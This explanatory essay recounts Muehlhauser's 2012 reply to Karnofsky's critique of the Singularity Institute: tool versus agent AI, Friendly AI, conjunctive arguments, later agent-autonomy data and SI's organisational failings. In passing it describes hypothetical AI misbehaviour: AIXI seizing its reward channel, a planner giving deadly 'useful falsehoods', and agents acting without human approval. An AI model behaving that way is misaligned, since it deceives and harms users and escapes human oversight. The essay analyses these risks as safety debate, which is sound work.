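# Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 reply to Holden Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

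## What was Muehlhauser replying to?

Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute (SI), published *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* on the discussion site LessWrong on 10 July 2012. SI was a small Californian nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Muehlhauser was replying to Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Two months earlier, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky had explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend SI to donors. He thought SI's argument for its work was wrong and badly made, and he saw little sign that the organisation could do that work. Muehlhauser conceded a good deal about the organisation but much less about AI.

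### The people and the organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist, co-founded SI in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. He then came to think that machines far more capable than people could be a danger to them, and from about 2005 the institute turned to that danger. By 2012 outsiders knew it mostly for the Singularity Summit, a conference it had run since 2006, and for LessWrong, rather than for technical research. Yudkowsky had published the Sequences, more than a million words of essays on reasoning, on LessWrong. SI was small, with a budget of $541,080 in 2009. In January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

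Muehlhauser came to SI as an intern in April 2011. SI hired him as a research fellow that September and made him executive director in November, though by his own account he had never managed anything before. He had run SI for about six months when the critique appeared. Most of the organisational record that Karnofsky objected to predated Muehlhauser's time as director, which made it easier for him to be frank about it.

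Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities do the most good per dollar. Its early work covered fields such as international aid, where charities usually repeat activities that have some track record. SI was outside GiveWell's scope until it started GiveWell Labs, a programme open to any kind of giving opportunity.

Donors had been asking about SI for some time. In *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short GiveWell blog post, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, that managing them deserved serious discussion, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He also wrote that he did not consider SI a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. When a reader asked in January 2012 whether he still thought so, he replied that he stood by all of it. By then he had interviewed SI's representatives and had a long exchange, later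 made public, with Jaan Tallinn, an SI supporter. The first interview gave him the impression that SI had no use for more money. Its representatives later implied that it did, but in his view they showed no interest in explaining why to him.

Karnofsky already took the subject seriously when he published his critique in May 2012, and he had considered his objections carefully. He explained that he had long attributed his doubts to a layman's poor understanding of the issues. After many conversations with SI's supporters and with informed people outside its circle, he concluded that the doubts were relevant and that SI had published no clear answer to them.

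### The ideas in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can. Karnofsky used the term for something stronger, a computer "vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way", because that was the machine SI worried about. Muehlhauser took his definition of existential risk from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. It is a risk that threatens to cause the early extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable future development.

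SI's central idea was Friendly AI, meaning a very capable AI whose goals are good for people and stay so. Karnofsky found no concise statement of the argument for it that satisfied him, so he wrote out his own impression:

1. There is some chance that someone will create an AGI within the next 20 to 100 years.
2. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and will act so as to get the highest score.
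3. It will be so much more powerful than people that they will be unable to stop it from reshaping the world to that end.
4. Everything therefore depends on whether the utility function fits reasonably well with what people want.
5. The things people value are a tiny subset of the things that are possible, so without great care the function will not fit, and the result will be the end of humanity or worse.
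6. Somebody must therefore work out a theory of "Friendliness" in time for the first powerful AGI, and either build the machine or pass the theory to those who will.

Karnofsky's best-known objection was to the second step, where he thought SI had assumed something it needed to prove. His example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings to see another, or ignore the advice. The program doesn't drive the car, and it has no reason to trick the user into accepting a route.

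He called software of this kind a tool and contrasted it with an agent. In his account, both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed body of data D. An agent then carries out A, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for a human reader, including what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions also score well. Karnofsky reasoned that programmers can choose to build a tool rather than an agent wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it. He cited Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, which acted as an agent when it competed on the television show *Jeopardy!* but could as easily have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each.

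SI's writers had discussed something that sounds similar, an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions. Karnofsky carefully distinguished it from his tool. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was either an AI with its own goals that people hoped to confine, or one carefully designed with the goal of answering helpfully. His tool had no goals, so there was nothing to confine. The main theoretical dispute between the two sides is whether a very capable system could really be a tool in this sense, and Muehlhauser left most of that argument to Yudkowsky.

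### The critique

Karnofsky posted the critique only on LessWrong, on the assumption that everyone who would care about it read the site. GiveWell as a whole stood behind the decision not to recommend SI, but he asked readers to attribute the arguments to him alone. He numbered three objections to SI's case about AI:

1. An AGI built to maximise a supposedly "Friendly" utility function would still be extraordinarily dangerous.
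2. SI had neglected the distinction between tools and agents.
3. SI's scenario was conjunctive, meaning that it needed many separate claims all to be true, and was therefore unlikely.

Karnofsky also briefly raised doubts about whether AGI was close enough to matter, whether it would be as powerful as SI supposed, and whether even a hostile AGI would attack people when it could bargain with them. People had already debated these questions a fair amount, and he did not rest his conclusion on them. He wrote that he would have found SI's case strong if these had been the only objections.

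Karnofsky's second set of objections concerned SI as an organisation. He said that its public arguments were weak, that it lacked impressive endorsements, and that it had not sought out tests of its own performance. He thought its people believed, without support, that they were more rational than others. He also cited a gap between SI's goals and its daily activities, and a large theft in 2009. GiveWell did not normally publish such personal judgements, but Karnofsky thought them unavoidable here because SI was not proposing to repeat something that had worked before and a donor would be betting on its people.

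Two shorter parts followed. In one, he rejected the argument that SI deserves money even if its chance of success is tiny, and noted that SI's most prominent figures rejected it too. In the other, he called reducing existential risk a promising cause, but advised donors who cared about it not to give to SI for now and to save their money for later grants in the same field.

Karnofsky hoped his critique would lead to one or more of three results. New arguments might change his mind, in which case he would probably try to raise money for SI. SI might accept the objections, work harder to address them and be a better organisation in a few years. Or SI might prove unable or unwilling to change, and lose some support, which would free resources for other ways of doing good. He expected any of these results to serve SI's mission, even if it hurt SI as an organisation.

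Muehlhauser responded to each of these in July. He hoped for the first but did not expect Karnofsky to change his opinion overnight. He wrote that the second had already partly happened, because he had conceded many of the objections and begun work on them before the critique was public. He thought the third was unlikely because changes were under way, but acknowledged that SI might still fail to raise enough money, perhaps even because of the reforms, which cost money and do not excite donors. He also agreed that the mission mattered more than the organisation.

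### What counted as SI's answer

Karnofsky showed Muehlhauser a draft of the critique and printed his comment at the top of the published version. In it, Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past organisational competence, or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group and said he was working on both kinds of problem. Karnofsky counted the comment as a significant mark in SI's favour.

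In the comment, Muehlhauser blames SI's management for the complaints he accepts and its failure to explain itself for the others, but he does not grant that Karnofsky was right about AI. The comment therefore committed him to showing reforms for the first group and producing the missing clear writing for the second.

Karnofsky promised to read and carefully consider up to 50,000 words that SI had officially endorsed, through either its executive director or a majority of its board, and cleared for public release. He would not promise to read every comment on his post, because anyone can write a comment in a few minutes and there might be hundreds. After reading the endorsed material, he might change his views, read further or stop. The material could lower SI's standing with him as well as raise it, so SI had a reason to choose it carefully.

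SI used a little over a quarter of the allowance. In a comment under his July post, Muehlhauser authorised three texts, 13,940 words in all:

- the July post itself;
- a long comment on recent reforms at SI, which he had written under the critique in May;
- Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, a separate post of 12 June 2012.

One of the three still opened with a disclaimer that it was not meant as part of the 50,000-word response. A reader suggested removing the disclaimer, and someone replied in the thread that this had been fixed.

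Muehlhauser's May comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* now opens with a link to the full July reply. In the comment, he sets out to argue "for one small point", that SI was going through comprehensive changes. He wrote it as a quick supplement to the critique, and it became SI's main official evidence of reform.

### How the July post is laid out

Muehlhauser wrote mainly for a broad audience and only secondly for Karnofsky, and he ordered the post accordingly. He begins with four claims, each linked to the part of the post that defends it. The first is that reducing existential risk is a critical concern for many people, given their values, and the second is that AI is probably the most important such risk. The third is that SI can buy many kinds of AI risk reduction more efficiently than other groups can. The fourth is that these points, with others, weigh against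 many of Karnofsky's conclusions. Muehlhauser then gives instructions for commenters and promises that SI will answer every question asked in a set format, so that the exchanges can later be used in a list of frequently asked questions.

Three background sections then defend the first three claims. The first section is mostly a quotation from Bostrom on how much an existential catastrophe would destroy. If Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and a life lasts about a century, some 10^16 lives are at stake, not counting settlers in space or minds running on computers. Karnofsky had already called the cause promising, so this section is more relevant to newcomers than to him.

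In the longest part, headed "My replies to Holden, point by point", Muehlhauser goes through the critique from beginning to end. He starts with GiveWell Labs, the three hoped-for outcomes and the vagueness of SI's arguments, then addresses the three numbered objections about AI in order. Next he responds to the organisational complaints, each under its own heading, and briefly discusses tiny probabilities. In the summary that follows, he also answers the advice to withhold donations, and in a short conclusion he describes the post as closer to the beginning of the conversation than to its end.

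The arrangement makes it easy to check that Muehlhauser addressed every major complaint. But the July post only summarizes two of the most important matters. The full list of reforms is in the May comment, and the full argument about tool AI is in Yudkowsky's post.

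## How did he answer the objections about AI, and what did he take from Yudkowsky?

Muehlhauser treated Karnofsky's first two objections about AI as one. He argued that the danger of a "Friendly" AGI counted against SI only if tool AI was a safer alternative, and he relied on Yudkowsky's argument that it was not. Karnofsky's third objection was that SI's scenario depended on too many claims all being true. Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky had misunderstood what SI wanted its researchers to do.

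### The danger of a "Friendly" AGI

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that SI had built a vastly superhuman AGI, written a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and persuaded 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check it. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if SI then switched the machine on. He thought the argument might define safety wrongly, or the programmers might capture their own values faithfully but the values might prove disastrous. Or the goals might be sound but the machine's model of the world might have a flaw that nobody noticed until it had changed a great deal. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter, on cryptography, where researchers still make mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice. Karnofsky's main intuition was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

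In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and added more difficulties. An AI's values might change for the worse when it revised its basic picture of what the world contains. The best researchers might not be clever enough, or might prefer a machine that made them rulers of the universe. The idea of Friendly AI might even be incoherent. The human brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but there is no such proof yet that a machine can stably pursue a set of preferences about the world. He still thought people had to try, because otherwise they would almost certainly get an unfriendly AI.

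By this reasoning, a 90% chance of disaster is a reason to avoid Friendly AI only if some other course offers better odds, and the alternative Karnofsky named was tool AI. Muehlhauser therefore wrote that the first objection "punts" to the second, meaning that it depends on the second. Without tool AI, he argued, Karnofsky was left with the claim that Friendliness theory can at best reduce the risk, which SI had been saying all along. He thought Yudkowsky's post had defeated the second objection, so he concluded that both failed.

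### Yudkowsky's post on tool AI

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), to which Muehlhauser and the researcher Carl Shulman contributed, makes four main points, the first of which is about expertise. Yudkowsky described a "Friendly AI programmer" as someone who can read a mathematical design and see what it would do in the real world. His example was AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's equations for an ideal agent that learns about its surroundings and acts to maximize its reward. A specialist reading the equations would see that such a machine would try to seize control of its reward channel. AIXI also assumes a boundary between itself and its environment, so it might drop an anvil on its own head.

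Yudkowsky thought building a tool would take the same specialists as building an agent. He called the tool a "planning Oracle" and argued that its builders would also have to give it a predictive model of the world and a way to find the user inside that model. He compared this to sales optimisation, where someone who can do it for an orange company can also do it for a banana company. He conceded that the builders of a planner that never modified itself would avoid one set of problems, and said he would then put less emphasis on hiring people with experience in reflective mathematics, which deals with systems that reason about themselves.

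His second point was that planners can do harm too. In the exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that scores every possible action and reports the best. Yudkowsky replied that no program can go through every possible action, and that even Google Maps does not check all routes. He also gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, where it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20. A planner that improved on human solutions to such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own code, so it would be much more powerful than a route finder.

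Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the plans. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, its users cannot verify that the protein will fold as predicted. The builders might then require plans that people can understand, but he thought this would cause new problems. He adapted an example from a LessWrong commenter in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies, with 99.999% reliability, that the patient will soon die of it whatever he does. The patient kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and meets the program's goal. If the builders scored the program on the goodness of the outcome instead of the accuracy of the patient's beliefs, it might output useful falsehoods.

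The example applies only to a program that chooses its words for their effect on the reader. Karnofsky excluded such programs by defining his tool as one that displays its results by a fixed procedure, so the example does not count against it. Yudkowsky needed to show that no fixed procedure could make a superhuman plan understandable, and this became the subject of their later exchange.

Yudkowsky's third point answered the charge that the Singularity Institute had neglected tool AI. Tool AI had not been the obvious solution for John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky or I. J. Good, all pioneers of the field. The leading textbook spent three and a half pages on AI risk without mentioning tool AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured merging people with machines, and other researchers preferred other approaches. Most software also acts without waiting for human approval. Computers reallocate memory automatically,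 for example, and high-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds. This is a fair excuse for not having discussed tool AI before 2012, but it is weak evidence against the idea, because most of those researchers had not thought of Friendly AI as the obvious solution either.

Finally, Yudkowsky argued that choosing between designs was itself a job for full-time specialists. They would have to compare the risks of self-modifying programs with those of other programs, and work out what people gain when a plan has to pass through a person. He admitted that he had made little progress in describing that gain precisely. This supports his case for more research, but it also means that he could not yet say how much safer a tool would be.

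### What Muehlhauser borrowed and what he added

Muehlhauser used the first two points as his answer on tool AI, and quoted the passage on AIXI and the orange company at length. He used the third later to explain why SI had never answered Karnofsky's particular objections. From the fourth he concluded that humanity needs experts on "This Whole Damn Problem", whatever skills that turns out to require. But he gave none of Yudkowsky's examples of harm, so anyone who read only the July post would learn that tools have hidden "gotchas" but not what one looks like.

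He also left out Yudkowsky's direct reply to the 90% estimate. Yudkowsky agreed that most goals that look plausible at first would be fatal even if programmers proved that the AI would keep them, and he thought the hard part was choosing the right thing to prove. But he argued that human wishes are only finitely complicated, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 capable people would miss something. This reply answers the first objection on its own terms and doesn't depend on tool AI, so it would have been a useful backup argument.

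Muehlhauser himself added that because agents are powerful, there are incentives to build them, and even if the first six teams are careful enough to build only tools, "the 7th team could still build Agent AI and destroy the world." He acknowledged that Karnofsky had not made the mistake of thinking tools alone would solve the problem.

Karnofsky had already discussed this race for power. He thought a programmer who unleashed an agent for the sake of power would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and would be just as likely to ignore a theory of Friendliness that slowed the project down. He thought the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. The July post does not answer this, although it is a serious difficulty for SI, because the seventh team threatens Friendliness theory as much as tool AI. When a reader asked in the comments whether governments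 could ban dangerous research, Muehlhauser replied that a ban on AI would be much harder to enforce than one on nuclear weapons. He reasoned that bombs need rare material and heavy equipment, whereas AI research needs a few computers, and inspectors could not easily tell dangerous code from other code.

Muehlhauser also added a response to Karnofsky's suggestion that a tool-AGI might help so much with the problem of Friendliness that it would make all earlier theory pointless. He accepted that a Friendly AI team might well use tool AI if it found a safe way to do so, but he saw it as one of the researchers' tools, not a replacement for them.

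### Karnofsky's answer on tool AI

Under *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Karnofsky himself used AIXI to try to make his proposal more precise. If programmers had an efficient approximation of AIXI, they could write a program that computes the best policy, prints it in readable form, and answers questions about its effects, but contains no instructions for carrying it out. A fixed procedure with no goal of its own would do the printing and answering. People would examine the policy, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then carry it out by other means. After enough rounds of this, they might automate more of the process. Karnofsky claimed this was better than developing Friendliness theory before anyone had a working AGI, because the programmers could learn from experiments.

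Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not even represent such a request. It predicts its own sensory inputs by combining a huge set of programs, and nobody knows what the parts of those programs stand for. Its goals can concern only those inputs, so a user cannot ask it to bring about something in the outside world. Its plans are only motor commands, so it has no readable reasoning to print. He also thought questions about a plan's effects were harder to answer than they looked. If a plan to rescue someone's grandmother from a burning house destroys her music collection, the AI can report the loss as an effect worth mentioning only if it has information that people care about music.

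Karnofsky answered that ordinary developers had repeatedly solved problems of this kind. His example was Google Maps, which works from limited inputs and does not think as people do, yet makes good predictions about the world and displays them clearly. Yudkowsky objected to the analogy. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to explain a given recommendation. He called arguing from a favourite comparison "reference class tennis", because each side can always choose a different one. He hoped to keep parts of his own AI understandable to its programmers, but expected this to be perhaps 30% of the difficulty.

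In his last comment, Karnofsky guessed that the Netflix team did have good interfaces for understanding its system. He asked SI for detailed examples of existing software where the tool approach had failed and proof in advance had worked better. A reader offered cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation code. Yudkowsky had shown that one precise version of a tool would not work, but not that every version would fail, and Karnofsky had no version precise enough to test.

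That matters for Muehlhauser's chain of argument, which requires tool AI to be no safer than a Friendly agent. He claimed only that tool AI "isn't that much safer". If it is even somewhat safer, part of the second objection still stands, and therefore so does part of the first.

The argument also depends on tool AI being the only alternative, which Karnofsky disputed in the comments under *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. Even if tools were not safer, he wrote, there might be safer approaches that SI had not considered or that nobody could develop until the technology had advanced. He saw it as a problem for SI if other approaches were less dangerous than the one it was promoting.

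Muehlhauser stood by the word "punts" but said that he and Karnofsky seemed to be talking past each other. He thought an FAI programmer's job already included studying tool AI and other approaches. The self-improving agent that people associated with SI was only one possibility under consideration. This is a reasonable defence of hiring such people, but it doesn't defend the particular approach that Karnofsky had called dangerous, so Karnofsky's first objection, as he stated it, still stands.

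### The conjunctive scenario

Karnofsky's third objection was that SI's work would probably become irrelevant. He thought Friendliness theory mattered only if AI jumped suddenly from specialised programs to AGI. Without such a jump, ordinary software might change the world so much that earlier theory became useless, and some of SI's work seemed to him like designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He also thought Friendliness might come from ordinary development. His example was Apple's voice assistant, Siri, whose makers, as far as he knew, could judge its intelligence only by how helpful it was. He put the chance at over 90% that SI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

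Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky had misunderstood the term "FAI team", a confusion he called common and understandable. He said the team would develop expertise in AI risk generally, including a sense of which research was likely to stay relevant, rather than spend decades on one design without checking whether it still mattered. He called SI's case "pretty disjunctive", meaning that it could succeed by any of several routes, because SI did not need a detailed forecast of how people would build AGI in 30 years. Karnofsky accepted that his objection applied less to this wider mission, but he thought such a mission required a more impressive organisation.

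Many people also believed that SI's case depended on a hard takeoff, a very fast rise of an AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Muehlhauser set out an argument that did not need one:

1. Machines will eventually perform most tasks, because people can copy and modify them easily.
2. Those machines will not necessarily do things we like. Advanced systems may be inherently goal-directed, tools may be unsafe, and there will be economic incentives to turn tools into agents.
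3. Research and coordination can improve the odds that machines do things we like.
4. We should start now, because the work may take a long time, the incentives may be bad, AI may be fairly near, and the change may come quickly.

The change could be quick even without a hard takeoff because of what Muehlhauser called a "computing overhang". Computers powerful enough to run an AGI may exist long before anyone writes the software. Once someone does, the world might go from one autonomous AI to 10 billion as fast as people could copy the software onto that hardware. He had condensed the whole argument from the outline of a paper that he, Shulman, Paul Christiano and Nick Beckstead had lacked the resources to write.

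Both men cared whether the argument needed every step to be true or only one of several routes to work, and an example with invented numbers shows why. If a conclusion needs five independent steps, each with a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If any one of three independent routes is enough, and each has only a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

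By this test, Muehlhauser's four steps are a conjunction. Someone who doubts that research can help has no reason to start it now, however sure they are of the first two steps. If the steps are independent and each is 90% likely, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. At 70% each, it is 24%. The support for each step is disjunctive, since he usually gives several reasons and one might be enough. That makes each step easier to believe, and the word "eventually" makes the first easier still.

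The argument is therefore less fragile than the scenario Karnofsky attacked, and one commenter said this part of the post had eased earlier worries about SI. But the argument's conclusion is also more modest. It supports work on AI risk in general, and someone could accept all four steps and still agree with Karnofsky that SI's existing theory would probably prove irrelevant.

### Did tools become agents?

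The second step's claim about economic incentives is effectively a prediction, and the record by 2026 largely supports it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent AI agents on the market at the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to make at least three tool calls on its own, such as running a program or opening a web page, and be able to change things outside the conversation. These criteria are close to Karnofsky's distinction between displaying an action and carrying it out. In 2024 and 2025, developers released 24 of the 30 or gave them major new abilities to act. ChatGPT and the search service Perplexity both date from 2022 and gained such abilities later, which is the change Muehlhauser expected. Because Staufer and colleagues selected products that act as agents, we can't use the index to estimate what share of all AI use is agentic.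 They also cite a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents, but warn that such figures are prone to hype.

Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculation from action, but developers have chosen to build AI products that do both. A single chat product can now answer a question and leave the user to act on the answer, or operate websites for the user and ask for approval before a purchase. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, works without such pauses once a user has started it. Some business agents start by themselves when an email arrives.

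Users are loosening their control as well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the company's own records, including those of its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users still watched the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. On the company's wider service for developers, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures cover one company's customers up to early 2026, and Anthropic used its own model to classify the calls. Later that spring, according to InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026), the company added a mode that asks for approval only at selected checkpoints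 for sensitive operations.

This gradual removal of checks resembles Karnofsky's proposal for data collection, in which programmers would drop steps of human review once experience showed that the process worked. So the record supports Muehlhauser on where the incentives would lead and Karnofsky on how developers would proceed. It doesn't show whether the result is safe. These products also don't show that an AGI will pursue a single fixed goal, as in the scenario Karnofsky attributed to SI, because a program can act without maximising anything.

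AI has also become the research aid that both men imagined, though in the form of agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that the intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every human day. At the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules.

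## Which criticisms of the organisation did he accept, and which did he dispute?

Karnofsky made six complaints about SI as an organisation. Muehlhauser rejected only the complaint that SI's staff spent their time on the wrong things. He conceded that SI lacked impressive endorsements and that it had lost a large sum to theft. He partly conceded that its arguments were weak, that it avoided tests of its performance, and that its people thought too highly of their own rationality.

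Karnofsky used only public information. He wrote that SI's staff would overwhelmingly prefer the whole truth to a softened version, and he meant this as high praise.

### Arguments and endorsements

Karnofsky had examined a very large share of SI's public arguments and found no clear answer to any of his three objections about AI. He took this as evidence against SI's competence, because raising awareness of AI risk was one of its main goals. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser agreed in part. He quoted the writer Chris Hallquist, who had tried to describe Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson and found Yudkowsky's points "not clearly articulated at all". But Muehlhauser blamed a lack of resources. He said that SI had a huge number of possible objections to answer, and that it needed capable researchers who would accept non-profit salaries and give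 up an academic career.

That explains why SI had not answered everyone, but SI had already written at length in the Sequences. Muehlhauser listed six documents he had written to make the case clearer. Karnofsky had already read one of them, a 2012 paper Muehlhauser wrote with Anna Salamon of SI, and complained that it assumed an AGI would be an agent, which was the point he disputed. Muehlhauser also thought that the Sequences and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, had raised more awareness than a set of precise academic papers would have. He offered this only as his impression, and it doesn't address a complaint about clarity.

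Karnofsky reasoned that claims as momentous as SI's, if well argued, should have won over more impressive people. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and to Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no public statement in which either agreed with SI's particular views, and from their talks at the Singularity Summit he thought they disagreed. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think that safety came from transparency and strong institutions. When Karnofsky interviewed SI's representatives in February 2011, they told him that Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 they had raised over the past year. But Karnofsky thought a donor might pay for the conference, or for ambitious technology generally, without accepting the theory of Friendliness.

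Muehlhauser called the complaint about SI's lack of endorsements "generally true". In partial defence, he noted that the leading AI textbook discussed Friendly AI and the work of SI's associates while ignoring the older and much larger academic field of machine ethics. The textbook treated the ideas as worth discussing, which is less than endorsing them. He explained that, to his knowledge, SI had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and said this was changing. But SI's representatives had told Karnofsky 17 months earlier that they were already working to gain more prestigious affiliations. Either they had done little work or it had produced little, so Karnofsky had some reason to discount a second promise.

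### Tests of its own performance

Karnofsky believed that charities often fail because they don't find out when they are doing badly. A business that makes something useless loses its customers, but a charity can do useless work and keep its donors. He wanted SI to set itself challenges that outsiders could judge, such as winning better endorsements or developing harmless, commercially viable inventions. He welcomed the strategic plan and monthly updates that SI had recently begun to publish, but found their goals either very basic, such as designing a new website, or very vague, such as publishing more papers.

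The two sides had already discussed inventions in the 2011 interview. SI's representatives said it had few achievements partly because it had often changed course. For example, Yudkowsky had started a programming language called Flare, then decided it was the wrong problem. The representatives were also wary of patents and commercial products, because releasing knowledge useful for building AGI in general could work against their aim of getting a Friendly AI built before an unfriendly one. Karnofsky replied that SI could keep to harmless fields such as speech recognition and translation software, which could bring in money and prestige as well as test its abilities. The representatives broadly disagreed, but said they were still discussing the question and might change their minds.

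In July 2012, Muehlhauser rejected commercial projects because they would mostly be large distractions from SI's mission. He thought they better suited the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which SI was spinning off to teach reasoning skills. He agreed that SI should test itself wherever it could, but said this was hard for an organisation that makes forecasts 30 years ahead. He weakened this excuse by pointing out that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did the same kind of work and had many peer-reviewed publications and some major awards.

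Muehlhauser accepted the principle but didn't name a test. A reader, TheOtherDave, proposed one in the comments. SI would publish a detailed plan for a research team's first six months, with criteria for judging after three months whether the team was still on the right problem. Donors would pay into a fund that returned their money if SI missed its target, so sceptics could support the plan without first trusting SI. Muehlhauser called the idea promising but estimated it would take 40 to 100 hours of work, and he had other urgent things to do.

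### Rationality and success

SI's people often wrote as if they were more rational than other people, or understood rationality better. Karnofsky had read and enjoyed most of the Sequences, but he did not think they proved this. He wrote that a series of pleasant and accurate essays on what makes a good basketball player would not show that the author could play. He thought the best evidence would be impressive achievements, such as successful businesses, prestigious awards or clear innovations, or else the accumulation of wealth and power. He also thought SI's belief in its superior rationality was doing harm. When others rejected its arguments, SI seemed inclined to blame their reasoning instead of re-examining its own. It also seemed to hire, and listen to, people who already shared its views.

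Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky had misunderstood "rationality" as cognitive scientists use the word. He said that rationality predicts success only when other things are equal, and cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich for the finding that it does so weakly. He joked that inheriting a billion dollars was a more reliable route to success. Karnofsky answered in the comments that among people as privileged as most of SI's supporters, rationality was a strong but imperfect predictor of success. He agreed that success was not part of the definition of rationality but still thought it was the best evidence of it. Muehlhauser pointed out that the studies he relied on were of privileged Westerners, and wondered whether Karnofsky had a different measure of rationality in mind.

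The strength of the correlation between success and rationality limits what either man could infer about one from the other. If the correlation were 0.2, to take a hypothetical figure, then on a simple linear model someone two standard deviations above average in success would be expected to be only 0.4 standard deviations above average in rationality. With a correlation of 0.7, the figure would be 1.4. So if Muehlhauser was right about the research, SI's lack of achievements was weak evidence against its staff's rationality. But he still had to show that they were unusually rational, and he offered no test results or other evidence of this.

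One commenter suggested that both men were right about different things. Psychologists' tests mostly measure obvious errors, such as letting the spin of a wheel affect a guess at how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Hardly anyone's life goes wrong because of such errors. The commenter thought that more practical errors cause the serious harm, and that Karnofsky was unusually good at avoiding them, which helped explain why GiveWell had done better than SI.

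Muehlhauser still thought people at the Singularity Institute (SI) were generally more rational than most, but he admitted that they, himself included, had often overestimated their rationality. He also wrote that SI's leaders had frequently been "pretty irrational about organizational development". He had been blunter in May, when he explained in the comments under Karnofsky's critique why SI had neglected basic management for years. He wrote that money was not the barrier to doing many of these things: "it was a gap in general rationality." This fits poorly with his July explanation of SI's unclear arguments, which he blamed on a shortage of money and staff.

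The May admission led a reader of Karnofsky's critique to question SI's views on AI as well. SI had ignored well-known advice on running a nonprofit, available in any introductory book, so the reader asked how likely it was that SI had also skipped the basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Competence in one field is only loose evidence of competence in another, but SI had invited the comparison by claiming a general skill.

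### Movement-building before research

SI's stated aim was to build Friendly AI or develop the theory for it. Karnofsky saw its staff spending most of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, while Yudkowsky seemed busy with popular books. SI published little for the number of people it employed. Karnofsky considered the defence that making people more rational would eventually bring SI's mission more and better support. If that was the plan, he thought, SI had even more need to test whether its own views came from superior rationality.

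Muehlhauser found this complaint "pretty easy to answer". He argued that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a pool of clever, altruistic people concerned about AI risk, large enough to include a few "superhero mathematicians". SI had neither until very recently, and he said the way to get both was to attract supporters through LessWrong, the Harry Potter story and the Singularity Summit.

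SI's representatives had already given this reasoning in the 2011 interview, when they said that they were still laying the groundwork for a team and that the project could later cost several million dollars a year. They were then spending about $500,000. They listed "evangelism" among SI's activities, alongside theory and academic publishing. The order of work is also reasonable, since mathematicians must hear of the problem before an institute can hire them to work on it.

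Muehlhauser did not say at what point recruitment would end and research would begin. A reader asked how donors could know that their money would not just pay for more movement-building, with no real progress, since people naturally turn to such work when they are stuck on a hard problem. Muehlhauser sympathised, and had been pressing for a series on open problems in Friendly AI since SI hired him. Yudkowsky planned to start writing it in mid-August. Another reader found it "unsettling" that SI was still at an early stage after more than a decade, but decided to wait for the series. Muehlhauser's defence therefore justified past recruitment better than further recruitment.

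### The theft and the missing audit

In 2009, thieves took $118,803 from SI, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. Karnofsky thought that such a large theft from such a small organisation meant a major failure of hiring, internal controls, or both. He also complained that SI had never satisfactorily explained to the public what had happened or where the legal case stood.

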